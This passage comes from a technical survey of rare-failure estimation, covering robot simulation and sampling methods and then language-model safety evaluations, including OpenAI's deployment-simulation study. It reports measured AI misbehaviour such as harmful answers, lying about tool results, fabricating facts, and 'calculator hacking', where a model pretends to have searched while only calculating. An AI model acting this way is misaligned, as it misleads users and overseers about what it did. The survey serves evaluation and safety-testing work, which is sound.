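Suppose a real test costs 100 times as much as a simulated one, the system fails 20% of the time, and simulation and reality disagree in 5% of scenarios. Then V is 0.16, D is 0.05, and r is about 0.067, or one scenario in 15. To match the precision of 100 real tests, the evaluator needs about 532 simulations and 36 real tests, which together cost about 41% as much as the 100 real tests. Even if simulation were free, the cost couldn't fall below 31%, because D/V is 0.31 and only real tests can measure the simulator's errors.

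### Why a simulator that is 98% right can be useless

Suppose the system fails 1% of the time and the simulator disagrees with reality in 2% of scenarios. Then V is 0.0099 and D is 0.02, so under the formula we should ignore the simulator, even though it is right in 98% of scenarios.

If a system fails in 1% of scenarios, a program that always predicted a pass would be right 99% of the time. When failures are rare, V is almost equal to the failure rate, so the simulator has to be wrong less often than the system fails. If the system fails once in 1,000 scenarios, the simulator has to be right more than 99.9% of the time.

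But this verdict applies only to a simulator whose results count in full, with real tests spread evenly over all scenarios. Angelopoulos and colleagues relax both conditions. They multiply the simulated results by a number chosen to minimise the variance, which works like β in the control-variate formula. They also derive an *active* rule that tests more often where the simulator is less reliable:

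r(x) = γ × √u(x), capped at 1

Here u(x) is the expected squared difference between simulated and real results in scenario x, and γ depends on the costs and on how the errors are spread. As in Neyman's rule, the number of tests rises with a square root, in this case the square root of u(x). The evaluator runs real tests on every scenario whose expected error is above a certain level.

How much these changes help depends on which kinds of mistakes make up the 2%. The following figures assume the evaluator knows how often the simulator is wrong when it predicts a failure and when it predicts a pass.

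| The simulator's errors, with 1% real failures | Cost with a fixed rate and reduced weight | Cost with the active rule |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 2% of scenarios, no missed failures | 77% | 6% |
| False alarms in 1.5%, half of all failures missed | 95% | 68% |
| False alarms in 1%, every failure missed | 100% | 100% |

The costs are percentages of the cost of reaching the same precision with real tests alone. In the first row, the evaluator tests every scenario that the simulator flags, plus one in 50 of the others as a safeguard. About 490 real tests and 9,900 simulations give the same precision as 9,900 real tests. In the second row, the best plan is to test all the flagged scenarios and about one in six of the others.

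If the evaluator follows the first plan and the simulator misses half the failures, reaching the same precision takes 128% of the budget needed without the simulator. Each failure that the simulator missed but a real test finds then has a weight of 50. Angelopoulos and colleagues more generally conclude that the active rule performs worst when it is overconfident about scenarios where the cheap result is often wrong.

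### Experiments and the cold start

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their rules on Chatbot Arena, a dataset of comparisons between language models' answers. They used 1,073 comparisons to estimate how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1. The expensive rating was the majority of ten judgements by Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one came from a small Gemma model trained on comparisons between other models. The active rule needed about 40% of the budget that expensive ratings alone would have needed to reduce the typical error to 5 percentage points.

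Both raters in that experiment were language models, which may have made the cheap one an unusually good stand-in. In another test, people judged whether a system's answers were correct and supported by a source document. Both the fixed rate and the active rule did better than human labels alone, but the active rule was only slightly better than the fixed rate. The cheap rater's estimates of its own uncertainty varied little between answers, so the active rule had little basis for choosing among them. On several datasets, a version given the true errors did much better, so better estimates of where the cheap rater is wrong would be valuable.

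The evaluator needs V, D and u(x) to set the testing rates, but needs expensive results to learn them. This is the *cold-start* problem. In some experiments, Angelopoulos and colleagues collected an expensive rating for each of the first 200 examples and estimated the settings from those ratings. An evaluator with 100 real tests could cover only half that many examples.

They had more success taking the settings from comparisons between other models. A robotics team could similarly use paired tests of earlier versions of its system, though the new version may fail in different places. The settings could also come from the simulator's own uncertainty. If the simulator gives a scenario a failure probability g, and g is correct, then u(x) should be g(1 − g). But a simulator in which every mug is dry would give wet mugs a low g too, and therefore a low u(x), so the active rule would send few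 real tests to the scenarios where the simulator is most wrong.

### Picking robot trials one at a time

Robot trials usually happen one after another, so the evaluator can revise the plan after each result. Kadane's *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata* showed that an evaluator sampling from several groups can order the samples so that, whenever sampling stops, the variance is the lowest possible for the money spent. If a group already has n tests, one more cuts the variance of the overall estimate by W²σ²/(n(n + 1)), where W is the group's weight in that estimate and σ² is the variance of results within the group. A natural plan is therefore to run the next test in the group with the largest cut per dollar.

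This works when there are a few groups with several tests each, but a robotics laboratory may have hundreds of combinations of task, object position and camera angle, most of them untested. Researchers then use a *surrogate model*, which learns from the real results so far and predicts the rest. The two studies below used surrogates instead of a physics simulator.

In *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) wanted to know how each of several policies performs on each of many tasks. Their surrogate is a small neural network that takes a label for the policy and a numerical summary of the task's written description that gives extra weight to the verb. It can therefore use results on one task to predict results on a similarly worded one.

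They chose the next trial using a measure called *Bayesian active learning by disagreement* (BALD). They ran the surrogate ten times with random parts of the network switched off, which gave ten slightly different predictions. BALD scores a possible trial by the uncertainty of the averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of the separate ones. If half the predictions give a 10% chance of success and the other half give 90%, the score is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If all ten give 50%, the score is zero because the predictions are identical, so running the trial would not improve the surrogate even though the outcome is uncertain.

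Neyman's rule would assign more tests to a group whose outcomes are like coin tosses than to any other group of the same size and cost. It differs from BALD because it is designed to estimate an average precisely, which requires averaging out the noise in unpredictable groups, while BALD is designed to choose trials that improve the surrogate.

Changing tasks takes time because someone has to rearrange the scene, so Anwar and colleagues divided each score by 1 plus a multiple of the time needed to switch. They began with one random task, ran each selected trial three times, and selected the trial at random in one step out of ten.

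Anwar and colleagues tested the method by replaying existing results, including those for five policies on 81 real tasks from one study and four policies on 29 real tasks from another. It usually estimated average scores more accurately than choosing tests at random, for the same testing effort. It was only marginally better at predicting the full spread of outcomes, and not on every dataset. The 81-task study had run each policy only once per task, so they had to assume how much results would vary between repeated runs. They also say their surrogate tended to overfit the few results available at the start, which is another form of the cold-start problem.

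### What 100 selected trials can do

Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, collected a much fuller set of real results. They trained the robot policy π0 on three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and putting a block into a lidded pot. They tested it on a real arm with the object at every position the arm could reach on an 11-by-11 grid, using three table heights and three camera viewpoints. This took 2,331 trials of about a minute each. Operators gave partial credit, for example by scoring the pot task from 0 to 6.

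Because the researchers had the full results, they could replay an evaluation with a budget of 100 trials and check the resulting predictions for all the other configurations. Each replay began with 30 random trials, and the method chose the other 70.

They compared several surrogates, including a *Gaussian process*, which predicts each score from the scores of similar configurations, and a *deep ensemble*, which trains several neural networks on the same data and measures how much they disagree. They also compared BALD with other selection rules, such as choosing the configuration with the most uncertain prediction, or the one whose test is expected to reduce uncertainty most across all configurations.

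Active selection typically matched the best accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials. On a measure that also rewards realistic uncertainty, it needed 50 to 65 fewer. A deep ensemble with BALD was the best combination overall. Active selection's results also varied less between replays than those of random testing, which matters to an evaluator who will run the evaluation only once.

Some of that saving may come from the surrogate model rather than the choice of trials. Liao and colleagues paired random testing only with a Gaussian process, so comparing it with a deep ensemble and BALD changes both the surrogate and the method of choosing trials. They describe random testing as a strong baseline and acknowledge that it could have used any surrogate.

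Like a shortlist of likely failures, the selected trials have no importance weights, so they don't give an unbiased failure rate. An evaluator can estimate the rate by averaging the surrogate's predictions over all configurations, weighted by how often each occurs in use, but this estimate is only as accurate as the surrogate. The 30 random trials at the start can provide an unbiased but noisy estimate on their own.

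A simulator could reduce the need for those random trials by supplying the surrogate's first predictions, much as Parashar and colleagues used one in their search for failures.

### Betting on a simulator that is wrong but informative

Chen and colleagues question whether a simulator has to resemble reality at all. They point out that importance sampling and bias correction work best with a faithful simulator, but engineers who train robots often get better results by deliberately varying a simulator's physics. They argue that a simulator used for evaluation can also be "wrong but informative".

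Their method draws real tests at random and uses simulators to decide how much each result should count:

1. Assemble a bank of simulators, and reduce each to the mean and variance of the scores it predicts.
2. Before each real test, combine these into one predicted mean m and variance v, giving more weight to simulators that predicted earlier real results well.
3. Set a bet b = λ|m − τ|/v, capped at 1, where τ is the current estimate of the real average and λ is a caution setting between 0 and 1.
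4. Run the test, record its score y, and update the estimate to τ = Σby/Σb.

If every bet is 1, the estimate is the ordinary average. The formula comes from the Kelly rule in gambling, under which a gambler stakes more when the expected advantage is large compared with the uncertainty.

Suppose the bank predicts a mean of 0.30 with a variance of 0.04, and λ is 0.5. If the current estimate is 0.50, the next result counts in full. If it is 0.32, the next result has a weight of 0.25, and if it is exactly 0.30, the method skips the test. New results therefore barely change the estimate when it is close to the bank's prediction. This protects a good estimate from noise if the prediction is right, but makes errors hard to correct if the prediction is wrong.

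Chen and colleagues prove that betting beats the ordinary average only when it reduces the variance by more than the square of the bias. For 100 tests of a system that fails 20% of the time, the ordinary average has a variance of 0.0016. Even if betting removed all of that variance, a bias of more than 4 percentage points would make the result worse. If betting removed half, the limit would be 2.8 points. With 10,000 tests, the limit would be only 0.4 points even if betting removed all the variance, so a biased bank becomes less useful as real tests accumulate.

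The condition also limits what "informative" can mean. For independent tests drawn from the same distribution, equal weights give the lowest variance unless the weights depend on the results. Any gain from betting must therefore come from that dependence. Here it pulls the estimate towards the bank's prediction, which also causes the bias. The simulators still need a kind of fidelity, even though they don't have to model the robot, because their weighted prediction has to be close to the real average that the evaluator wants to know.

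### The evidence for betting

The experiments fit this narrower reading. Chen and colleagues had a real robot arm move a bucket to a target and measured how far from the target the bucket landed. Their "simulators" were banks of invented probability distributions with no connection to the robot. Most of the banks beat the ordinary average, especially in later trials, but a bank of 17 distributions skewed towards low values did not.

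The 90 test runs are weaker evidence than 90 independent runs would be. They were overlapping windows of 30 trials from a single series of 119, which is long enough for only three windows that don't overlap. The reference answer came from the same 119 trials and had a margin of error of about 13%.

In another experiment, one simulated humanoid was used in place of the real robot. The invented distributions often did better at first, but ten versions of the physics simulator with different settings did better in later trials. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that invented distributions may be less efficient than a simulator whose results correlate well with reality.

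An evaluator can't check the bias condition directly, because Chen and colleagues could not estimate its terms. They suggest tracking the method's *wealth* instead. This is a running total that starts at 1 and grows when the bank correctly predicts whether the next result will be above or below the current estimate. If the bank has no predictive advantage, there is at most a 5% chance that wealth is 20 or more at the end of the test.

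High wealth doesn't show that the estimate is accurate, and Chen and colleagues warn that wealth isn't the probability of beating the ordinary average. Suppose the true average is 0.3, the current estimate is 0.5 and the bank predicts 0.1. The bank will tend to win its bets while the estimate falls towards 0.3, and will start losing only after the estimate drops below 0.3.

### An interval that stays valid

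*Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026), a later paper by two of the same researchers, proposes a safer use of the idea. The simulators no longer affect how much each real result counts. The method bets against every possible value of the real average and rules out a value once the bets against it have multiplied their stake by 20. Bets against the true value have no expected profit, so the chance of ever ruling it out is at most 5%.

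The method gives a 95% confidence interval that is valid even if the simulators are useless. Good simulators improve the method's bets, which rules out wrong values sooner and narrows the interval. The evaluator can also check the interval after every test and stop at any time, which an ordinary statistical test doesn't allow. The guarantee requires independent real tests from the same distribution. So far, Chen and Weng have given only synthetic examples.

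The rule of three still limits the interval. A bet against a failure rate of q can multiply its stake by at most 1/(1 − q) each time the system passes, because a larger bet could lose more than the whole stake on a failure. After 100 passes in a row, even the largest possible bets rule out only failure rates above about 3%, however good the simulators are.

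## Estimating rare failures of language models

If a language model answers a billion queries a day, a failure that occurs once in a million answers will happen about 1,000 times a day. Ordinary test sets are too small to detect it reliably. They typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A test of 1,000 queries would miss such a failure 99.9% of the time, and by the rule of three, a test with no failures would still be compatible with up to three million failures a day.

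An evaluator can run the language model itself as often as the budget allows, and so needs to simulate only its users, by collecting or inventing their prompts. Each run costs far less than a road test, but measuring a one-in-a-million failure rate to within 20% by random sampling still takes about 25 million answers, and a person or program has to judge every one.

### Unusual prompts and unlikely answers

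A failure rate of one in a million could mean that one prompt in a million always causes the failure, or that every prompt causes it one time in a million. The second is possible because a language model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Repeating a prompt thousands of times can reveal its unlikely answers, but not failures on untried prompts.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much evaluators can miss by checking only a single answer to a request. They gave 313 harmful requests to five open, safety-trained models, without trying to trick them, and used another model to judge the answers.

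| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column is sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, these errors alone would make about 63% of requests appear to have a harmful answer. Olmo's figure is 17.9%, so the judge probably makes this mistake less often, at least on Olmo's answers. The models are also small, so the percentages are a poor guide to frontier systems.

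For unlikely answers, importance sampling works better than it does in driving. A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. If the evaluator draws answers from a proposal model q instead of the original model p, the importance weight of an answer y is

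w(y) = Π p(yₜ | earlier tokens) / q(yₜ | earlier tokens)

This weight is exact, whereas the weights in driving came from curves fitted to traffic recordings. But multiplying many ratios is again a problem when answers are long. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% at each of 200 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 17,000.

Nobody can calculate the probability that a user will type a particular unusual prompt, so the evaluator has to sample from past use or make up a distribution.

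### Low-probability estimation in small models

Wu and Hilton (2024) set out the problem of *low-probability estimation* for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The task is to estimate how likely an output is under a fully specified distribution of inputs when that probability is too small to measure by random sampling.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" studied models with one, two and four layers. The models always output the most likely next token, so the only randomness was in the inputs. These were short strings in eight styles, such as Python code or Spanish text, with every token drawn independently. The rare event was the model outputting a particular token, which had a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

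These models are small enough to run on 4.3 billion random inputs, which provided the reference answers. Each method could then use up to 65,536 runs. Even the reference answers are noisy for the rarest events, since a one-in-a-billion output would appear only about four times.

Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with *activation extrapolation*, which records the model's internal values, or activations, on ordinary inputs and estimates how often such values would produce the target token. This method doesn't look for inputs that cause the event. In the better version, they split each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, treated the parts as independent, and combined every first part with every second part, which turned n real samples into n² artificial ones.

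Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. But it has to find inputs that cause the event, which can be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is infeasible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

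### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, sought to use a small test to estimate how bad the worst prompt in a much larger deployment would be. For each test prompt, they measured the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives the evaluator a useful measurement even when every answer in the test was harmless.

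They then used *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. For large n, they assume that

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants fitted to the ten highest-risk prompts in the test. Suppose Q is 10⁻⁸ for one prompt in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for one in 1,000. The exponent has halved as n rose tenfold, so the forecast is 10⁻² for one prompt in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000. A test in which nothing went wrong can therefore predict that some prompt in a larger deployment will fail one time in ten.

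The main experiments covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal curve to all the test prompts, was off by a factor of about 250. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and this happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

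These are useful forecasts, but the large average error means that some were very far off. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one fixed sentence rather than of any harmful answer, which takes many more runs to estimate. Each forecast was based on only ten prompts, so it depends heavily on which prompts were in the test. The fitted curve can't account for failures in deployment caused by kinds of prompts that the test didn't include.

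### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability that each prompt elicits a harmful answer, sampling from an altered version of the model under test that gives harmful answers more often. They kept the altered model close to the original by blending the two models' token probabilities and by letting the original model finish each answer. They chose the settings with a form of the cross-entropy method, using a tenth of the requests.

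Estimates from 1,000 or fewer samples generally agreed with the failure rates in 10,000 ordinary answers per request, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For probabilities of around one in 10,000, 500 samples were enough. The ordinary answers can't confirm estimates for much rarer failures. Even at a probability of one in 10,000, a set of 10,000 answers will contain no failure 37% of the time, and the comparison left out requests where no failure appeared.

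The method also showed that rewording a request can greatly change the estimated risk. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without trying to make them more effective. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was below one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Testing one phrasing very precisely is a poor use of a budget if users will phrase the request in hundreds of ways.

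In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri also used a less safe version of a model, but without importance weights. They measured the failure rates of several blends of the two models and found that the logarithm of the failure rate fell roughly in a straight line as the blend approached the original. They extended that line to estimate the original's failure rate.

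The test used Qwen 3 4B and 200 harmful requests, with 100,000 reference answers per request. The "30×" describes how well the method, given requests with no failures in 100 answers, separated those that failed at least once in the reference from those that never did. This tests ranking, so the estimated rates could still be wrong. The method beat importance sampling, but that comparison used the less safe model as the proposal distribution, without Angell and colleagues' tuning.

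### Reaching a rare event in steps

Another family of methods approaches the failure in stages, so it doesn't need a proposal that produces the failure directly. The evaluator can treat a one-in-a-million event as six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of following from the last. At each stage, the evaluator keeps the runs that get closest to the event and generates variations of them, then multiplies the probabilities of all the stages together.

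*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied this to activations, using Wu and Hilton's problem and small models. Importance sampling often found no input that caused the rarest events, so it estimated their probability as zero. Searching among activations produced fewer of these zero estimates. Under measures that treat overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat activation extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model.

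The older extrapolation method could score better on measures that penalize underestimates heavily, because it tends to overestimate. For a safety decision, overestimating may be the better error. The new method also depends on a fitted model of which activations are normal, so errors in that model carry over to the estimate.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a prompt leads to an extremely long answer or to endless repetition. The method needs only the model's answers, so it can test commercial systems. A fixed rule generated each prompt, a string of 40 tokens, from random numbers and a small model's vocabulary.

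The target for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. The search used intermediate thresholds of 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, each reached by a tenth of the runs at that stage. About a third of the final batch reached the target, so the estimated probability was 0.1³ × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The search took 3,700 runs, and the same number of random samples would have produced about one such answer. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%.

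In four setups, the average of five repeated estimates fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. But the failure rate depends greatly on the invented prompts. One Nemotron model produced overlong answers 54.5% of the time when the prompts came from its own vocabulary, and 0.9% when they came from another model's. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are not estimates of how common these failures are in deployment.

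*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) also deals with varied inputs, but uses the cross-entropy method to concentrate sampling on those that cause errors. It reports relative standard errors of about 1% for error rates between 0.1% and 0.01%. Random sampling would need 10 million to 100 million runs for the same precision. Among models that all scored above 99.9%, error rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4, which an ordinary test set would be too small to show.

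*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of unlikely answers by applying the stepwise idea to partial answers. The method samples only from the original model, so it doesn't require training a proposal model. It regularly shifts its sampling budget towards partial answers whose activations suggest that the rare event is more likely.

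### Under-coverage

In the earlier drone example, a proposal centred on rightward gusts almost never drew the leftward gusts that cause most crashes. This fault is called *under-coverage*, and proposals for language models can have it too.

Suppose a model fails once in a million answers, and 60% of the failures are of one kind and 40% of another. An evaluator samples from a proposal distribution in which the first kind makes up half of all answers, but the second kind is half as likely as in the original model. In 1,000 samples, the evaluator sees about 500 failures, all of the first kind. The reweighted estimate is 0.6 in a million, with a calculated error of about 3%, but it is actually 40% too low.

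The estimate is still right on average, but only because about one such evaluation in 5,000 will include a failure of the second kind and produce an estimate about 2,000 times too high. Drawing half the samples from the original model helped in the driving examples, but it wouldn't reveal the problem here, because 500 ordinary answers would almost never contain a one-in-a-million failure.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. If a fraction r of the proposal's answers are failures, the relative variance of an estimate from N samples is

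(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

The first term shrinks as failures become more common. In the second, χ² measures how much the proposal's mix of failures differs from the original model's. Evaluators usually can't measure χ² reliably, because the sample is missing the failures that contribute most to it. The sample therefore also lacks the usual warning sign, a few very large weights.

Yang and colleagues build their proposal in small rounds. Each round makes the event more likely but penalises departures from the original model, and the penalty grows if the observed weights become too uneven. The signal guiding the search should be broad. If the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, for example, the signal could favour any attempt to delete data. This wastes some samples on attempts that don't count as failures, but leaving out real failures can cause under-coverage.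 Yang and colleagues acknowledge that none of this guarantees coverage of failures that never appear in the samples.

They tested the method on 319 events with GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model. Most events consisted of a particular token appearing in a short continuation. These events have little to do with safety, but averaging the model's own token probabilities over ordinary runs gives their true probabilities accurately, even at one in a billion. The table gives the number of samples needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability, for ten-token continuations from GPT-2.

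| Event | Probability | Random samples | Samples from the proposal | Saving in total cost, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three common words in order | 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | None (59 times the cost) |
| Three words in order, one rarer | 1 in 170,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 8-fold |
| Three words in order, one rarer still | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| One very rare token (average of ten events) | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 87 million | 349 | 1,750-fold |

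Training the proposal is worthwhile only for very rare events. The savings were also smaller for Gemma-2 and for events that could happen in more ways, such as three words in any order. Failures that matter in practice can happen in far more ways, so under-coverage is likely to be a bigger problem for them. An evaluator can look for it by building several proposals with different methods. If their estimates disagree by more than their calculated errors, at least one proposal has probably missed some of the ways the failure can happen.

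### Directing a small budget of live tests

Suppose offline estimates put a model's failure rate at 1% on a high-risk group containing 1% of logged prompts, and at one in a million on the rest. The evaluator can run only 100 live tests, in which the model operates under real conditions and experts check the result. Testing a random sample of all prompts gives about a 1% chance of seeing any failure, compared with 63% if all the tests come from the high-risk group.

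Those 100 tests also check the offline estimate. If the 1% estimate were right, five or more failures would occur only about 0.3% of the time, so seeing that many would be strong evidence that the model fails more often under live conditions. Seeing no failures would prove little. The one-in-a-million figure can't be checked this way, though a few live tests on supposedly safe prompts could reveal a gross error in it.

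Jones and colleagues also used their forecasts to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many queries written by a cheap model or fewer written by a better one, with the aim of finding the riskiest query. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often right. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79% of the time. This accuracy is good enough to help divide a testing budget, but not to justify skipping a test.

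None of these experiments compared an estimate with failures counted in live traffic. For their "deployments", Jones and colleagues used larger sets of machine-written queries from the same source as the test set, at most 1,000 times its size. Angell and colleagues predicted the worst case among held-out reworded requests, which came from the same pool as the requests used to make the prediction. In live traffic, users change their behaviour over time and attackers adapt to the model.

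A developer could run the missing check of these forecasts by predicting failures from one month's traffic and counting them in the next. Jones and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which the developer tracks the highest elicitation probability during deployment and keeps updating the forecast. An OpenAI method starts from real conversations, but Eshra and colleagues note that it loses precision when failures are very rare.

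## Replaying past conversations to forecast a new model's failures

A developer about to replace one language model with another already has a large record of what users ask. In June 2026, OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which tested whether that record can predict how often the new model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used a new model to replay past ChatGPT conversations, forecast its failure rates, and compared the forecasts with the rates after release. This is the largest published comparison of simulated and real failure rates for a frontier model.

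These tests run the real model in simulated surroundings. The users' messages come from past conversations, and the software around the model is a copy of what ChatGPT runs on. The real-world test is the release itself, so any failure it reveals has already reached users.

### Five steps

The researchers call the method *deployment simulation*. It works as follows:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
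2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies with an automated audit for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet listed.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for an automated grader for each kind, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

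Every eligible message is equally likely to be selected, so the replies need no importance weights. The method is plain random testing, except that the scenarios come from the old model's users instead of the new one's.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation. The old model wrote the earlier replies, and no user responds to the new reply. A fault that builds up over several of the new model's replies could therefore go unnoticed. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve the estimates.

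The check in step 5 also can't reveal failures that the graders miss both times. The same graders produce both rates, so the check only tests whether a replay predicts what they will flag.

### Which failures would rise and which would fall

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of harmful content, such as hate, and most of the others were types of dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool returned. The sample excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the rates may not hold for them.

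The team checked forecasts for three later models. It made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The team therefore made its final GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the results, but not entirely before the release.

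The main baseline was OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" test, a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, which covers nine of the harmful-content categories. Over the three releases, real rates in those categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replays predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of those cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7.

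Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts were for extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. Without extremism, the replays score 9 out of 10 and the prompts 7 out of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Still, a test that every model passes can't reveal a change, and real extremism failures rose more than fivefold with GPT-5.4.

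### Against the assumption that nothing changes

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and release. The median error was a factor of 1.5.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because some kinds of failure are always much more common than others. In the published GPT-5.4 results, the forecasts correlate at about 0.88 with the real rates. Reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives a correlation of about 0.87 and a median error also about 1.5.

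Williams and colleagues had registered a prediction that replays would beat this no-change assumption. They scored each forecast by how unlikely it made the observed number of failures, then averaged the scores across categories. The replays did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse, so the prediction failed.

| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
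|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Common failures affect the score most. The replays predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, but the poor forecast for fabricated facts cancelled the gain in score from that. Most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking.

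The replays did better than the no-change assumption mainly in categories where rates moved. They had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other nine. Developers most need to know about changes, but dividing the results this way favours the replays, since the no-change assumption is bound to do badly in categories chosen because they changed. Nobody knows in advance which categories those will be.

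The replays did better in the registered comparison with the challenging prompts. The researchers converted the prompt scores into rates, using the relation between the two for earlier models, and the replays were more accurate in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). But the researchers don't treat this result as confirmatory, because they had corrected a mistake in the prompt-based estimates after seeing the outcomes. The correction worked against the replays, which had been more accurate in eight categories before it.

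### A 21-fold underestimate

In *calculator hacking*, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. The replays forecast that it would nearly disappear in GPT-5.4, falling to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast and three times the rate for GPT-5.2.

Sampling error can't explain the gap between the forecast and the real rate. The forecast implies three or four cases in the study's roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, whereas the real rate implies about 70.

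Calculator hacking also provides the best evidence for the audit in step 3. Williams and colleagues ran the audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found this behaviour, which nobody had been tracking when that model came out. They call the evidence limited because it covers only one fairly common behaviour, found in hindsight.

For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The team concluded that none occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with less than a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The conclusion depends on the audit catching every new behaviour that appears at least ten times, and one past success isn't enough to show that it does.

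### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions in which ChatGPT really runs. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The error of a forecast is then a product of two ratios:

forecast / real rate = (A / B) × (B / real rate)

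The forecast, A, is GPT-5.4's failure rate when it replays GPT-5.2's conversations. B is its failure rate when it replays its own. A/B measures the effect of using GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's. B divided by the real rate measures the effect of the environment, since the model and the source of the conversations are the same for both rates.

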